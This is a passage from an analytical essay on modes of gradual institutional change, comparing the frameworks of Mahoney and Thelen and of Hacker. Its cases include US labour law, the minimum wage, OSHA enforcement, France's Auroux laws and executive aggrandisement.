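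A rule may also gain new supporters who want something different from it. Alan Jacobs, in a chapter that Mahoney and Thelen discuss, gives the example of Social Security, the American public pension programme. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to finance it from contributions so that politicians could not expand it recklessly under pressure from populists. Long after the populist threat had faded, the same provisions protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it, presumably because people who have paid in feel that they have earned their pensions.

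But a new reading has little effect unless the people who apply the rule adopt it. Controlling an agency or a court can therefore matter almost as much as holding a majority in the legislature.

### The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the ban on job discrimination in the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The provision that created it nearly failed in Congress. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on work by Robert Lieberman, write that the version Congress passed was weak more or less by design. The commission could investigate complaints and try to settle them, but it could not sue private employers.

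Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and judges interpreted the law broadly. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), for example, a North Carolina power company required a diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund represented the workers. The commission had already issued guidelines requiring such tests to be related to the job. The Supreme Court deferred to these guidelines and ruled that such requirements could be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

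Mahoney and Thelen conclude that a weak rule became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Conversion can explain only part of this, because in 1972 Congress changed the rule itself and gave the commission the power to sue. Their claim is about the strength of the law as officials and courts applied it, not how much it changed who was hired and promoted.

### The Auroux laws

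In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen the country's weak unions and collective bargaining by giving labour more power in the workplace. According to Chris Howell's study, which Mahoney and Thelen summarise, the laws had roughly the opposite result. French employers, who were deeply hostile to unions, used ambiguities in the laws to promote firm-specific forms of representation that competed with the unions and weakened them further.

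Howell traces these ambiguities to the coalition behind the laws. The coalition included a minority from an older tradition on the French left that wanted workers to manage their own firms. The final laws were a compromise between different aims, and parts of them evidently suited employers who preferred to deal with employees without a union.

France was also in an economic crisis at the time, and unions might have lost members and influence under any labour law. The evidence that the laws caused the decline is therefore weaker than the evidence that they shaped it by giving employers a lawful alternative to bargaining with unions. The French employers also had an easier task than the civil rights groups in the United States, because they could apply much of the law themselves inside their firms, while the American groups had to convince judges.

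### Vocational training in Germany

German vocational training changed over a much longer period. In the late nineteenth century the imperial government gave organised artisans control over apprenticeships, partly to build up a conservative counterweight to the socialist labour movement. The unions opposed this system of training within firms. But as they grew, they took in more and more workers who had qualified through it, and they came to want to maintain it and share control of it. Mahoney and Thelen, who rely on a 2004 book by Thelen, conclude that the system became more robust because its coalition of supporters had grown.

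No single court ruling or change of government led the unions to support the training system. It trained many of the people who later joined them, which gradually changed the unions' interests. Whether this counts as conversion depends on how much weight the original purpose is given. The system was intended to weaken organised labour but ended up with unions among its main defenders, which is a large change of political function. But its practical task of training skilled workers in firms remained much the same, and legislators revised the formal rules during the same period.

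### How the modes combine

Institutions often change in more than one of these ways at once. *Ideas and Institutional Change in Social Security* (Béland, 2007) emphasises the effects of both layering and drift on public and private pensions in the United States. Drift can also lead to layering, since state minimum wages and other workarounds for a drifting rule are added rules.

These workarounds have limits. A president's executive orders apply only to the executive branch, court injunctions are usually temporary, and states differ in how willing and able they are to act. Galvin and Hacker argue that conflicts between the added rules and the old one can eventually worry even those who gain from the drift, and some of them may then accept a reform they had blocked.

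Drift can also lead to conversion. Snead (2022), in *The Supreme Court as an Agent of Policy Drift*, cites work by Jeb Barnes on how courts can reduce drift by applying open-ended legal principles to new claims. Vague wording protects a law from drift because officials and judges can stretch it to fit new conditions, which they cannot do with a minimum wage of $7.25.

Snead argues that the US Supreme Court can also make drift worse by removing this ambiguity. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected the right to strike in general terms. In 1938 the Court ruled in the union's favor against Mackay Radio, which had refused to take back four workers after a strike. But the Court also remarked, though its decision did not depend on this, that an employer could fill strikers' places to keep the business running. Employers could thus permanently replace strikers during a bargaining dispute.

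This remark mattered more as such disputes became more common and economic changes left strikers more vulnerable. By then, opponents of the unions could block amendments in Congress. In the formula E = f(R, x), the Court had changed f in 1938, and the later changes in x made the consequences much larger. The two causes are hard to separate. Snead's claim that American labour law would operate very differently without the Court's decisions is plausible, but manufacturing employment would have declined anyway.

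He notes that the Court can also contribute to drift by preventing states and other bodies from acting when Congress does not, or by restricting the discretion of the agency that enforces a law. In both cases the judges make an active decision, but much of its effect comes later, when others fail to update the rule.

### Where drift ends and conversion begins

Hacker and colleagues distinguish drift from conversion by what the actors do. In drift they need only prevent a rule from being updated, while in conversion they redirect it towards purposes beyond its original intent. Galvin and Hacker also exclude changes of interpretation from drift, but acknowledge that the two often overlap. The minimum wage is a clear case of drift and the Sherman Act a clear case of conversion, but lax enforcement of workplace safety law is much harder to classify.

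Congress passed the main American law on workplace safety in 1970, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces much of it. *Liberalism at Work* argues that Congress made worker protection depend on agency enforcement, and therefore on the political balance at the time. Mahoney and Thelen report that outcomes have differed greatly between presidents, depending on how vigorously the agency enforced the law. They treat this as drift because a gap has opened between the rule and its enforcement. Galvin and Hacker count a different situation as drift, in which the number of inspectors fails to keep up with population growth or with changes in the activities they regulate.

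An invented example helps to separate these situations. Suppose that an agency has 1,000 inspectors, that each of them visits 40 workplaces a year, and that the country has 4 million workplaces. The chance that a given workplace receives a visit in a year is

p = (inspectors × visits per inspector) / workplaces = (1,000 × 40) / 4,000,000 = 1%

This chance could fall to 0.5% for any of the following reasons:

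| What happens | What has changed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| The number of workplaces doubles, and the agency's staff stays the same | The surrounding conditions | Drift |
| The agency's new leaders tell inspectors to make half as many visits | The enactment, by instruction | Conversion, if they have redirected the law to a new purpose |
| Half the inspectors retire, and nobody replaces them | The enactment, by neglect | Disputed |
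| The legislature cuts the budget and halves the number of inspectors | A different formal rule, the budget | Open revision of that rule |

The first case is drift by any of these definitions, because officials do what they did before but have more workplaces to cover. The second case is not drift if drift requires a change in the surroundings, so Mahoney and Thelen stretch the term when they apply it to differences between administrations.

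But the second case is not always conversion either. If the agency's leaders decide that its main task is to advise employers rather than punish them, they have given the law a new purpose. If they only want fewer inspections, they have reduced the law's force without changing its purpose. The definition in Hacker and colleagues does not clearly cover this. It is probably simplest to call it a deliberate change in enactment and to use "conversion" only where officials have adopted a new reading or purpose.

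The unfilled posts are the hardest to classify. They resemble drift because they result from neglect, but the agency itself has deteriorated, not the fit between the law and its surroundings. Galvin and Hacker cite Suzanne Mettler's work on this kind of deferred maintenance within government and call it a particularly drift-like type of conversion. If the agency's leaders leave the posts empty because they want fewer inspections, the third case is much the same as the second.

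More than one of these kinds of change can happen under the same law. Congress raised OSHA's maximum fines in 1990, and the dollar amounts stayed the same until 2016. The fines drifted as the minimum wage does, losing value to inflation whatever each president told inspectors to do. A new administration could have ordered more inspections within weeks, but it would have needed Congress to restore the value of the fines.

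## When each kind of change is expected and how it is detected

The cases so far show that drift, layering and conversion all happen, but not why one happens rather than another. Mahoney and Thelen try to predict this from whether an institution's defenders can block changes to it and whether the people who interpret and enforce its rules have much discretion.

Vetoes are strong if a few powerful actors can stop a change, or if the political process has many veto points. They may be strong for one institution and weak for another. An independent central bank, for instance, may be able to block changes to financial rules but not to welfare. Discretion depends on, among other things, how complex the rules are and what kind of behaviour they regulate. Mahoney and Thelen match each combination of answers with a mode of change and with a "change agent", the type of actor who typically brings that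 change about:

| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Layering, by subversives | Drift, by parasitic symbionts |
| Weak vetoes | Displacement, by insurrectionaries | Conversion, by opportunists |

### The four change agents

Mahoney and Thelen expect displacement when vetoes are weak and discretion is low, because reformers gain little by reinterpreting the rules and defenders cannot stop them from replacing the rules. The typical agents of displacement are insurrectionaries, who openly campaign to get rid of an institution and do not always obey its rules. They are most likely to emerge among people whom several institutions disadvantage at once, because a shared position makes it easier to organise. Insurrectionaries want rapid displacement, so when it happens slowly, it is probably because they could not get it sooner.

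When vetoes are strong and discretion is low, reformers can often add new rules even though they can't repeal or bend the old ones. Subversives follow the institution's rules and hide how much they want to replace it, while promoting new rules at its edges and drawing support away from the old ones. Mahoney and Thelen classify the Brazilian campaigners for municipal health care as subversives.

Strong vetoes combined with high discretion should produce drift. A veto can keep a rule in place, but it cannot make anyone do the work needed to maintain the rule's effect as conditions change. Parasitic symbionts depend on an institution and exploit it in ways that undermine it. In Kenya, according to a study by Ato Onoma that Mahoney and Thelen summarise, confidence tricksters exploited a new system of land documents by selling forgeries. The fraud relied on people trusting the documents, but each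 forgery gave them less reason to. Politicians neglected to stop the fraud and offered to protect people's property in return for political support. Mutualistic symbionts, such as the German unions that came to support apprenticeships, also use rules they did not write, but in ways that help the institution survive.

Weak vetoes and high discretion should lead to conversion, since the rules allow several readings and the institution's defenders cannot stop anyone from adopting a new one. Opportunists have no settled view on whether the institution should survive. Opposing it would be a burden, so they use whatever it offers them, as French employers did with the Auroux laws. This usually makes them allies of the status quo. Insurrectionaries often need opportunists' support and have to win it by convincing them that change is coming anyway.

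These types describe roles, and the same person can be a subversive in one institution and an opportunist in another. The roles are hard to recognise in advance. A subversive who follows the rules and hides his aims looks just like a supporter. Some opponents do publish their plans, as Butler and Germanis did in their 1983 *Cato Journal* article "Achieving Social Security Reform: A 'Leninist' Strategy". Without such a document, a historian may be inferring the motive from the outcome. Almost anyone can count as an opportunist, because opportunists may or may not want to preserve the institution and may or may not obey its rules.

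### Hacker's table

Mahoney and Thelen write that they adapted their table from a 2005 chapter by Hacker. Hacker had published a similar table in his 2004 article, but with a different mode in every cell:

| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong vetoes | Hacker: drift. Mahoney and Thelen: layering | Hacker: conversion. Mahoney and Thelen: drift |
| Weak vetoes | Hacker: layering. Mahoney and Thelen: displacement | Hacker: revision. Mahoney and Thelen: conversion |

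In Hacker's account, someone who wants to change a policy can either work within it or try to replace it. How easily they can work within it depends on how much discretion the policy allows. Public pensions follow detailed formulas that leave officials little to decide, whereas tax breaks for voluntary workplace benefits let employers choose what to offer and to whom. The difficulty of replacing a policy depends on the political system, including the number of veto points and the balance between the parties.

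If the policy is flexible and the legislature is open to change, reformers can revise the policy, as Congress did with welfare in 1996. If the policy is rigid but the legislature is open, they add new policies beside it. American conservatives did this when they gained power in the early 1980s, the late 1990s and the early 2000s, creating tax breaks for individual private benefits that competed with public programmes. If the legislature is blocked but the policy is flexible, they convert it. If the legislature is blocked and the policy is rigid, the remaining option is drift.

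The two tables differ mainly because Hacker disagrees with Mahoney and Thelen about what a veto can stop. Hacker sees vetoes as stopping legislation, so a blocked legislature makes conversion more attractive. Mahoney and Thelen argue that defenders can also veto changes in how existing rules are applied, which makes conversion difficult wherever vetoes are strong. Hacker also treats an addition as new legislation that opponents can block, while Mahoney and Thelen think an addition can often get past defenders who would stop a repeal.

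The columns do not quite match either, because Hacker's low-discretion column covers only policies that also have strong supporters. Social Security has both precise rules and millions of older voters to defend it. Cash assistance for the poor had a weak and fragmented constituency, so even a version with very precise rules would not clearly belong in either column.

### Testing the tables on a fixed wage floor

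The federal minimum wage is a useful test because it is easy to place in both tables. American legislation has to pass many veto points, and officials have almost no discretion over what a single dollar figure requires, although they can decide how hard to look for violations. Hacker's table predicts drift, which is what happened. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts layering, and they argue explicitly that drift is less likely where discretion is low. They are partly right, since many states have added higher minimums, but their model does not account for the federal rate losing over a third of its purchasing power.

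One of their examples raises the same problem. They describe Japan's unrevised electoral districts as drift, yet no official had discretion over how many members a district elected. Their definition of drift does not require discretion either. They introduce discretion through cases of lax enforcement, such as workplace inspection. It seems better to drop discretion as a condition for drift. Discretion may even slow drift, since vague rules are easier to adapt.

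Hacker's table also does better than Mahoney and Thelen's on the Sherman Act. The law was vague and it was hard to get new legislation through Congress, so his table correctly predicts conversion: the courts turned the law against unions. Mahoney and Thelen's table predicts drift if one counts the veto points in Congress. They could reply that what matters is whether unions could veto a court's reading of the law, and unions could not. On that reading, vetoes were weak and their table also predicts conversion.

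That is a fair reply, but it shows that the prediction depends heavily on how an analyst measures vetoes. The same is true of the Auroux laws. A Socialist majority could have amended them easily, which suggests weak vetoes. But employers who wanted to weaken unions could not expect help from that majority, so they faced strong ones. Hacker's table predicts revision if vetoes were weak and conversion if they were strong. To make either table testable, an analyst would have to name the actor who wants the change and record separately whether opponents can block a new text and whether they can block a new reading of the existing one, all before looking at the outcome.

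Galvin and Hacker later gave a different list of conditions, writing that drift is most likely when political polarisation is high, when veto points are numerous and binding, and when rules have weak provisions for automatic updating. Their list covers indexation but not discretion, and it fits the minimum wage and the electoral districts better than either table does.

Drift can happen without strong vetoes. Even if a country's ruling party can pass any law within a week, a fine fixed by law at $100 will lose value if prices rise and ministers are busy with other things. Vetoes probably have more influence on how long drift lasts once somebody wants to end it.

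### What counts as evidence

A theory of when each mode occurs is of little use if researchers cannot tell the modes apart. In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) argued that earlier work lacked clear indicators for distinguishing drift, conversion and layering. They proposed observable indicators for several mechanisms of gradual change and checked them against existing studies of political economy. In 2020, Galvin and Hacker wrote that political scientists had a toolkit for detecting drift.

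The definitions themselves suggest what evidence to look for and what would count against each label:

| Mode | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Legislators repeal the old rules, or people leave them for competing ones | People keep using the old rules as much as before |
| Layering | Someone adds a rule on a known date, and the old rule then works differently | The old rule was already changing in the same way before the addition |
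| Conversion | The text is the same, but judgments, guidance or instructions show a new reading or purpose | Officials apply the rule as they did before |
| Drift | The text and its enactment are the same, but the surroundings and the effect have changed | Officials changed their enforcement over the same period |

Drift is the hardest to establish because a researcher has to show that something did not happen. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, note that by drawing attention to inaction that is difficult to see, the concept sets a high bar for empirical research. A reasonable standard has five conditions:

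1. Legislators could realistically have updated the rule but did not.
2. The rule's effect depends on its surroundings.
3. The rule does not adjust automatically.
4. Researchers can measure the change in effect.
5. The period is long enough to rule out a temporary fluctuation.

The first condition prevents researchers from calling every shortfall from an ideal policy "drift". If nobody had proposed an update, or no parliament could have enacted one, it is hard to say that the effect changed because legislators left the rule alone. The second and third exclude rules such as a percentage sales tax or an indexed pension. The last two are mostly about good measurement, but they exclude many claims about institutions "hollowing out" over a few years.

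### Applying the conditions to American labour law

The National Labor Relations Act meets the first condition unusually well, because opponents filibustered reform bills that had majorities in both houses of Congress. The Act's effect also depends on its surroundings. For example, its protection for strikers helped them less once economic change had left them more vulnerable. Nothing in the Act adjusts it automatically. Congress has not made a major revision since 1959, so the period is long enough.

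Measurement is harder. The long fall in union membership measures the Act's effects only indirectly, and the decline of manufacturing would have caused some of it under almost any labour law. More direct measures would be how often workers who try to form a union succeed, or how often employers permanently replace strikers.

The case also doesn't fit the definition of drift, which requires that enactment stay the same. Mahoney and Thelen cite research showing that union organising has gone very differently depending on whom the president appointed to lead the National Labor Relations Board, which interprets and enforces the Act. A researcher could try to separate the two influences by comparing years in which the boards held similar views. If organising still became harder between those years, that part of the change would be a better candidate for drift.

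It is reasonable to say that American labour law has drifted, since its surroundings changed and opponents blocked updates that had majority support. But the fall in union membership does not measure how far the law drifted. An update in the strict sense also has to restore the law's earlier effect, and it is doubtful that the blocked bills would have brought membership back to near its 1940s level.

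### The choice of baseline

To show drift, a researcher compares a rule's effect now with its effect at an earlier date, and the choice of date can determine the result. Suppose that a benefit is $80 a month in year 0 and that parliament raises it to $120 in year 10. The price index is 100 in year 0, 125 in year 10 and 150 in year 20. In the money of year 0, the benefit is worth

- 80 in year 0
- 120 / 1.25 = 96 in year 10, just after the increase
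- 120 / 1.5 = 80 in year 20

A critic of the government can correctly report that the benefit has lost a sixth of its value since year 10, while a minister can correctly report that it has lost none since year 0. If average pay doubled in money terms over the twenty years, the benefit fell by a quarter relative to pay, even measured from year 0.

Researchers who expect to find drift can therefore usually find a baseline that gives that result. Hacker anticipated part of this objection. He warned against assuming that a welfare state should naturally adjust to new risks, but argued that researchers cannot ignore the gaps left when it does not, because welfare states consist of aims as well as the means of achieving them. On this view, the baseline comes from the institution's own purpose. If a pension law was meant to keep old people out of poverty, researchers can ask whether it still does.

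This works less well for laws that came out of a compromise. One party may have voted for a pension law to prevent poverty and another to keep wage costs down, so there is no single purpose to return to.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by claiming that "the benefit has lost a sixth of its purchasing power since year 10" rather than that "the benefit no longer does its job", because the narrower claim does not depend on what anyone intended the benefit to do. It also helps to choose a starting date on grounds unrelated to the result, such as the year the law took effect, and to publish the figures for other starting dates.

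### Labels without explanations

Another common criticism is that the labels are applied after the fact. Béland and Powell, writing about continuity and change in social policy, repeat Daniel Béland's 2010 objection that terms such as conversion, layering and policy drift often describe a change without explaining it. For example, "the minimum wage fell in value because of drift" means only that prices rose and Congress did not respond. An explanation has to identify what kept Congress from responding.

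Mahoney and Thelen try to meet this objection with their table, which connects each mode with causes that a researcher could in principle observe beforehand. Hacker does the same with his. But the two tables disagree in all four cells, so they cannot both be right, and neither Hacker in 2004 nor Mahoney and Thelen in 2010 systematically tested theirs on cases they had not chosen as illustrations. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, adds that discretion is difficult to measure unless a rule sets a precise quantity, as the minimum wage does, and Mahoney and Thelen's table gets that case at least half wrong.

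The categories also overlap. The growth of Danish occupational pensions, for example, could be called either drift or layering. An institution can undergo several kinds of change at once, so the overlap is a problem mainly when researchers apply one label to a whole institution over fifty years and then count it as a case supporting a theory of that kind of change. They would do better to classify each change separately, recording its date and the part of the institution it affected.

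Scholars also disagree about how to distinguish degrees of change. Béland and Powell want researchers to separate institutions that show no meaningful change from those that change incrementally and those that leave their old path altogether. Capoccia doubts that there is a general way to draw these lines. Whether a change has transformed an institution depends on what one takes the institution's central logic to be, and scholars who disagree about that can end up arguing about words.

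### How institutions help their defenders

Capoccia's main criticism is that theories of gradual change include too little about stability. Both tables are meant for predicting which kind of change will occur, and neither has a cell for an institution whose rules and effects both stay the same. Mahoney and Thelen do argue that institutions survive only if people keep working to support them. They cite Dan Slater's study of Indonesia, where President Suharto's regime lasted so long because of the coalitions he built and rebuilt. But they say less about how an institution can itself give its defenders an advantage. Capoccia describes two ways this happens.

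The first is through the categories that laws and officials use to sort people and behaviour. If many connected laws use the same categories for a long time, people begin to think in those terms, and reformers who reject the categories must spend time and money changing minds before they can argue for a new policy. Capoccia cites Brian Steensland's work on proposals for a guaranteed annual income in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s. American social policy separated the "deserving" from the "undeserving" poor, and Steensland argues that this distinction was at the root of the proposals' failure, since they would have paid both groups.

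Established categories can also hold back conversion. Judges and officials have reputations to protect, so they may be reluctant to adopt a reading that conflicts with what the public and their colleagues take for granted. Following precedent also saves judges work once they have decided several cases the same way.

Unlike discretion, the consistent use of categories is often fairly easy to measure. Evan Lieberman and Prerna Singh, whose method Capoccia recommends, score each state from 0 to 9, with one point for each area in which it classifies people by ethnicity. The nine areas include the census, identity cards, marriage law and education.

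Capoccia's example is West Germany's "militant democracy", the body of law that allows the state to act against its extremist enemies. The constitution of 1949, later statutes and decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court all distinguish legitimate politics from activity that threatens the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". The distinction applies to political parties, associations, public assemblies and applicants for certain public jobs. In the 1970s the vetting of civil servants caused controversy at home and abroad, but the main parties broadly supported it and the court upheld it in 1975. In 2001 the government and parliament asked the court to ban the far-right National Democratic Party. The court dismissed the case because the police had many informers in the party. Most of the judges wanted to continue, but they fell short of the supermajority that the law required.

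The case shows that rules can survive decades of dispute and some disobedience without turning into something else. It is weaker evidence that the categories kept the rules stable. Memories of Nazism and agreement among the main parties could have done so by themselves, and Capoccia chose the case to illustrate the theory. Comparing countries with similar histories that used their categories less consistently would be a better test.

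The second advantage is control over timing. Suppose a scandal leads the public to demand reform, and the people in charge of the institution cannot refuse to discuss it. If they decide when the vote takes place, they can promise action, wait until the public loses interest, and then adopt a minor change or none. This works because most people have little time to follow any one institution, especially if its rules are technical.

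Capoccia draws on several examples from Pepper Culpepper's research on corporate governance. During the 2000s, French politicians responded to scandals over executive pay by calling for tighter rules, but governments repeatedly left the matter to industry committees and self-regulation. Laws in 2005 and 2007 imposed only fairly mild transparency requirements. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, when the press was paying unusual attention to shareholders' rights, the government proposed to reduce the protection of large shareholders. After two years of negotiation with managers' associations, it reached a compromise much closer to their position than its own. By then press attention had faded, and the managers' lobbying stopped even the compromise from becoming law.

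The Dutch case is stronger evidence than the German one because the order of events fits the mechanism: attention rose, talks dragged on, attention fell, and then the reform failed. But managers also had money and expertise, and might have won even a quick vote. If timing matters as much as Capoccia thinks, reforms with a fixed deadline should succeed more often than similar reforms without one.

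Control over timing can also produce drift. Capoccia notes that this control helps the people in charge when doing nothing would no longer be enough. For example, a minister who appoints a committee after a scandal is seen to act, even if the committee's main effect is that nobody updates the rule.

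## Where the decisions are in gradual change

A minister who appoints a committee and waits for the public to lose interest has made a choice, even though the law stays as it was. Anyone who counts only changes to the text as decisions will miss it. To test whether institutions really change without explicit decisions, a researcher has to look for at least five kinds of choice:

1. Somebody changes a rule by adding, replacing or repealing text.
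2. Somebody with authority over a rule adopts a new interpretation of it.
3. Somebody refuses to update a rule, or stops others from updating it.
4. The people who write a rule leave out automatic adjustment, such as indexation.
5. Many people do small things for their own reasons, without intending to change any institution.

The choice to leave automatic adjustment out of a law, as with the fixed dollar amount of the minimum wage, is easy to overlook because it may come decades before the law's effect changes. Galvin and Hacker observe that American policymakers try hard to include automatic updates because new legislation is difficult to pass. This suggests that leaving them out is sometimes deliberate, though an omission is a choice only if somebody considered including them.

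The small acts are also choices, but about other things. A family that moved from rural Tennessee to Chattanooga in the 1940s was deciding where to live, and its votes counted for less as a side effect.

The four modes of change differ in which of these choices they contain:

| | Changing a rule | Reinterpreting it | Refusing or blocking an update | Leaving out automatic adjustment | Small acts with no institutional aim |
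|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Always | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Common when it is slow |
| Layering | Always | Not needed | Common | Not needed | Common |
| Conversion | No | Always | Common | Not needed | Possible |
| Drift | No | No | Common | Sometimes a choice, sometimes an oversight | Common |

In layering, the people who add a rule are seldom deciding on the final outcome. The Danish metalworkers who led the way in the 1991 wage negotiations wanted pensions for their members and were not deciding the purpose of the state pension.

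The same is true of conversion, since judges who adopt a new reading may be thinking mainly about the case before them. Sometimes the new purpose emerges over many years. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of the YMCA, which began with a mainly religious mission and became a broader community organisation as society grew more secular. New leaders steered this change through many choices, but a historian would probably struggle to name the year the organisation was converted.

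Drift is the only mode with no "always" in the table. A rule that does not adjust automatically can lose its effect when enough people move house or raise their prices, even if nobody rewrites, reinterprets or defends it. So drift needs no decision about the rule at the time of the change, although this does not show that it usually happens without one.

### Blocked updates to American labour law

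Hacker and Pierson emphasise organised efforts to block updates. They describe "the fine political art of producing change by doing nothing", a phrase that Galvin and Hacker quote. The phrase is slightly misleading, because blocking an update can take a lot of work, and that work often leaves records.

The US Senate's records are especially good. To overcome a filibuster, 60 of the 100 senators must vote for cloture, a motion to end debate. Every cloture vote has a date and a tally. The U.S. Senate's *Cloture Motions* lists six such votes on a labour bill in June 1978, and the U.S. Senate records two more in 1992 and another two in 1994. Senate Democrats' *Senate Roll Call Vote #00227* gives the result of a vote in 2007. All eleven attempts failed:

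| Year | Aim of the bill | Votes for and against ending debate | Votes short at the best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Better enforcement of the National Labor Relations Act | 42–47 (7 June), 49–41 (8 June), 54–43 (13 June), 58–41 (14 June), 58–39 (15 June), 53–45 (22 June) | 2 |
| 1992 | A ban on permanently replacing strikers | 55–41 (11 June), 57–42 (16 June) | 3 |
| 1994 | A ban on permanently replacing strikers | 53–47 (12 July), 53–46 (13 July) | 7 |
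| 2007 | An easier way to form or join a union | 51–48 (26 June) | 9 |

The first of these bills passed the House of Representatives quickly in 1977, according to *“Compulsory Unionism” and Its Critics* (2017). Its supporters then weakened it to try to overcome a filibuster. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Battle Over Labor Law Reform*, broadcast on the thirteenth day of the filibuster, put the two sides' combined lobbying at five million pieces of mail and seven million dollars. After the sixth failed vote the bill went back to committee, as the US Chamber of Commerce noted in its column *The Voice of Business*. The Chamber thought labour's dominance of Washington was declining, but that the unions still had influence because a filibuster had been needed.

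The bills of 1992 and 1994 concerned the permanent replacement of strikers, which the Supreme Court had allowed in a 1938 remark. The House approved the first bill in July 1991. Multinational Monitor (1992) reported that Senate Republicans led by Orrin Hatch held out against it despite a last-minute concession from the main union federation, the AFL-CIO. Two years later, President Clinton (1994) backed a similar bill in a *Statement of Administration Policy*. This time a few Democrats helped the Republicans stop it, according to the Roanoke Times' *Striker Bill Fails in Votes*, and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, said his party would not change its position. In 1994 and 2007 the Senate voted only on whether to take up a bill.

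In ten of the eleven votes, more senators voted to end debate than to continue it. The threshold for cloture is a share of the whole Senate, so an absence helps the filibuster as much as a vote against it. On 15 June 1978, for example, 39 votes were enough to keep the filibuster going because three senators did not vote.

This is strong evidence that neglect alone does not explain why American labour law stayed the same. It is weaker evidence of blocked updates in the strict sense. The 1978 bill comes closest, because it was meant to enforce rights workers already had on paper. But a ban on permanent replacements would have overturned an interpretation more than fifty years old, and the 2007 bill would have changed how workers form unions.

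However, roll calls understate how much blocking takes place, because supporters who expect to lose may drop a proposal before it comes to a vote. After the 1994 defeat, business and labour observers told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that unions and the administration would have to moderate future proposals to have any serious chance. Galvin and Hacker count the Employee Free Choice Act of 2009 among the major attempts to revise labour law, but it never reached a vote in either chamber, so a researcher who looked only for failed votes would miss it.

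### Drift without blocking

Galvin and Hacker study how opponents block updates, but they concede that drift does not require blocking and that people may recognise drift only when it is well advanced. Until then, opponents of an update have nothing to block.

Mahoney and Thelen describe drift as a result of actors who "choose not to respond" to changed conditions. This wording is too broad. A legislator who votes against an update has made a choice, and so has one who knows about the problem and puts it off. But a legislator who has never heard of the problem has not chosen to ignore it. Similarly, if a parliament chooses to spend a year on tax reform, it would be a stretch to say that it also chose to let every fixed fine in its statutes lose value.

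Ignorance is also hard to prove. Records may show that officials warned a minister about a rule's declining effect, but a lack of such records does not show that nobody knew. The rules most likely to drift without a refusal are probably obscure ones whose losers are unorganised, and researchers are least likely to study these rules. The published cases may therefore exaggerate how often somebody blocks an update. Galvin and Hacker say that cases of deliberate blocking are the most theoretically interesting, which gives researchers a reason to choose them even if they are not typical.

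Mahoney and Thelen also accept that institutional change can be a by-product of struggles in which no party sought the result. Their account of monarchy may be an example. Kings repeatedly tried to defend the old ways while parliaments grew stronger, until little more than a vestige of royal government remained. Kings and parliaments made many well-documented decisions along the way, but perhaps no one intended the final arrangement.

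### Tolerated deviations

In *Under the radar*, Voronov, Glynn and Weber (2022) offer a theory from organisation studies of how an institution can change even while its members are trying to keep it as it is. They call this non-strategic change "institutional drift". It starts with a practice deviation, in which a person acts in a way that does not quite fit their role. Others present then tolerate the deviation, often without thinking, because politeness and a sense of mutual obligation make them want the interaction to go smoothly.

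The effect of a tolerated deviation depends on why people tolerate it. If nobody notices it, little or nothing changes. If people ignore it because it seems harmless, or find a way to see it as compatible with the institution's ideals, they slightly widen the range of acceptable behaviour. As these deviations accumulate, they can change what everyone regards as normal.

*Where Did That Come From?!*, a summary of the theory in the Journal of Management Studies, illustrates both outcomes with other researchers' studies. In one, a chef at a Japanese sushi bar departed from the usual script with his customers. He and the customers adapted to each other, and the institution did not change. In another, Japanese housewives started a social enterprise to provide better food for their families. The business did not seem to threaten the ideal of the dutiful housewife, and over time the women enlarged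 their role.

Voronov and colleagues expect people to tolerate a deviation more readily if it seems remote from the ideals they care about. They also expect more tolerance in stable periods, when a small departure looks less threatening. The resulting change is likely to be larger if many people deviate in the same way.

An invented example shows how far small steps can go. Suppose that an office is supposed to answer complaints within 10 days, and that colleagues overlook a delay if it is no more than 5% longer than what they have become used to. After n such steps, the normal time is

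T = 10 × 1.05ⁿ

After 15 steps the delay is about 20.8 days, more than double the original standard, even though each step added less than a day. If the colleagues compared each delay with the written standard instead, they would stop at 10.5 days. The mechanism therefore depends on people judging each deviation against recent practice rather than the written standard.

This differs from what historical institutionalists call drift, because practice changes even if the surroundings don't. In the formula E = f(R, x), f changes rather than x. It resembles conversion, except that nobody is trying to redirect the institution, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four modes.

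The theory's best-known illustration is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Diane Vaughan's study traces the disaster partly to engineers who tolerated growing risks, which gradually wore away NASA's strict safety norms. But the accident also followed an explicit decision. At a meeting the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching in such cold weather, and managers overruled them. An analyst could start with that meeting to explain the accident, but would have to go back through years of smaller judgments to explain why the managers found the risk acceptable.

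Voronov and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism, but their illustrations do not establish how common it is. The illustrations also do not show an institution changing without choices, since the engineers and the housewives made many, though apparently none about whether the institution should change.

### Executive aggrandisement

Some gradual change is deliberate at almost every step. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo uses the term "executive aggrandisement" for what happens when elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one by one. They typically use legal means, such as new laws, referendums and appointments.

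Turkey is one of her cases. In September 2010 Turkish voters approved a package of constitutional amendments that, among other things, enlarged the constitutional court and the council responsible for appointing judges. The government presented the package as a democratic reform, while critics feared it would give the government control of the courts. Voters explicitly decided to change Turkey's judicial institutions, even if they could disagree about where the amendments would lead.

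The House of Lords was also reformed through a series of dated acts, but governments with different aims passed them over more than a century. In executive aggrandisement, the same leader usually promotes all the steps, often within a few years, and gains from each of them, so it is reasonable to look for evidence of a plan.

The term "executive aggrandisement" describes who is acting and to what end, so it is not a fifth mode of change. A leader can pursue it by replacing a constitution (displacement), adding a new court beside the old one (layering) or appointing officials who will interpret existing laws differently (conversion).

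### Three different claims

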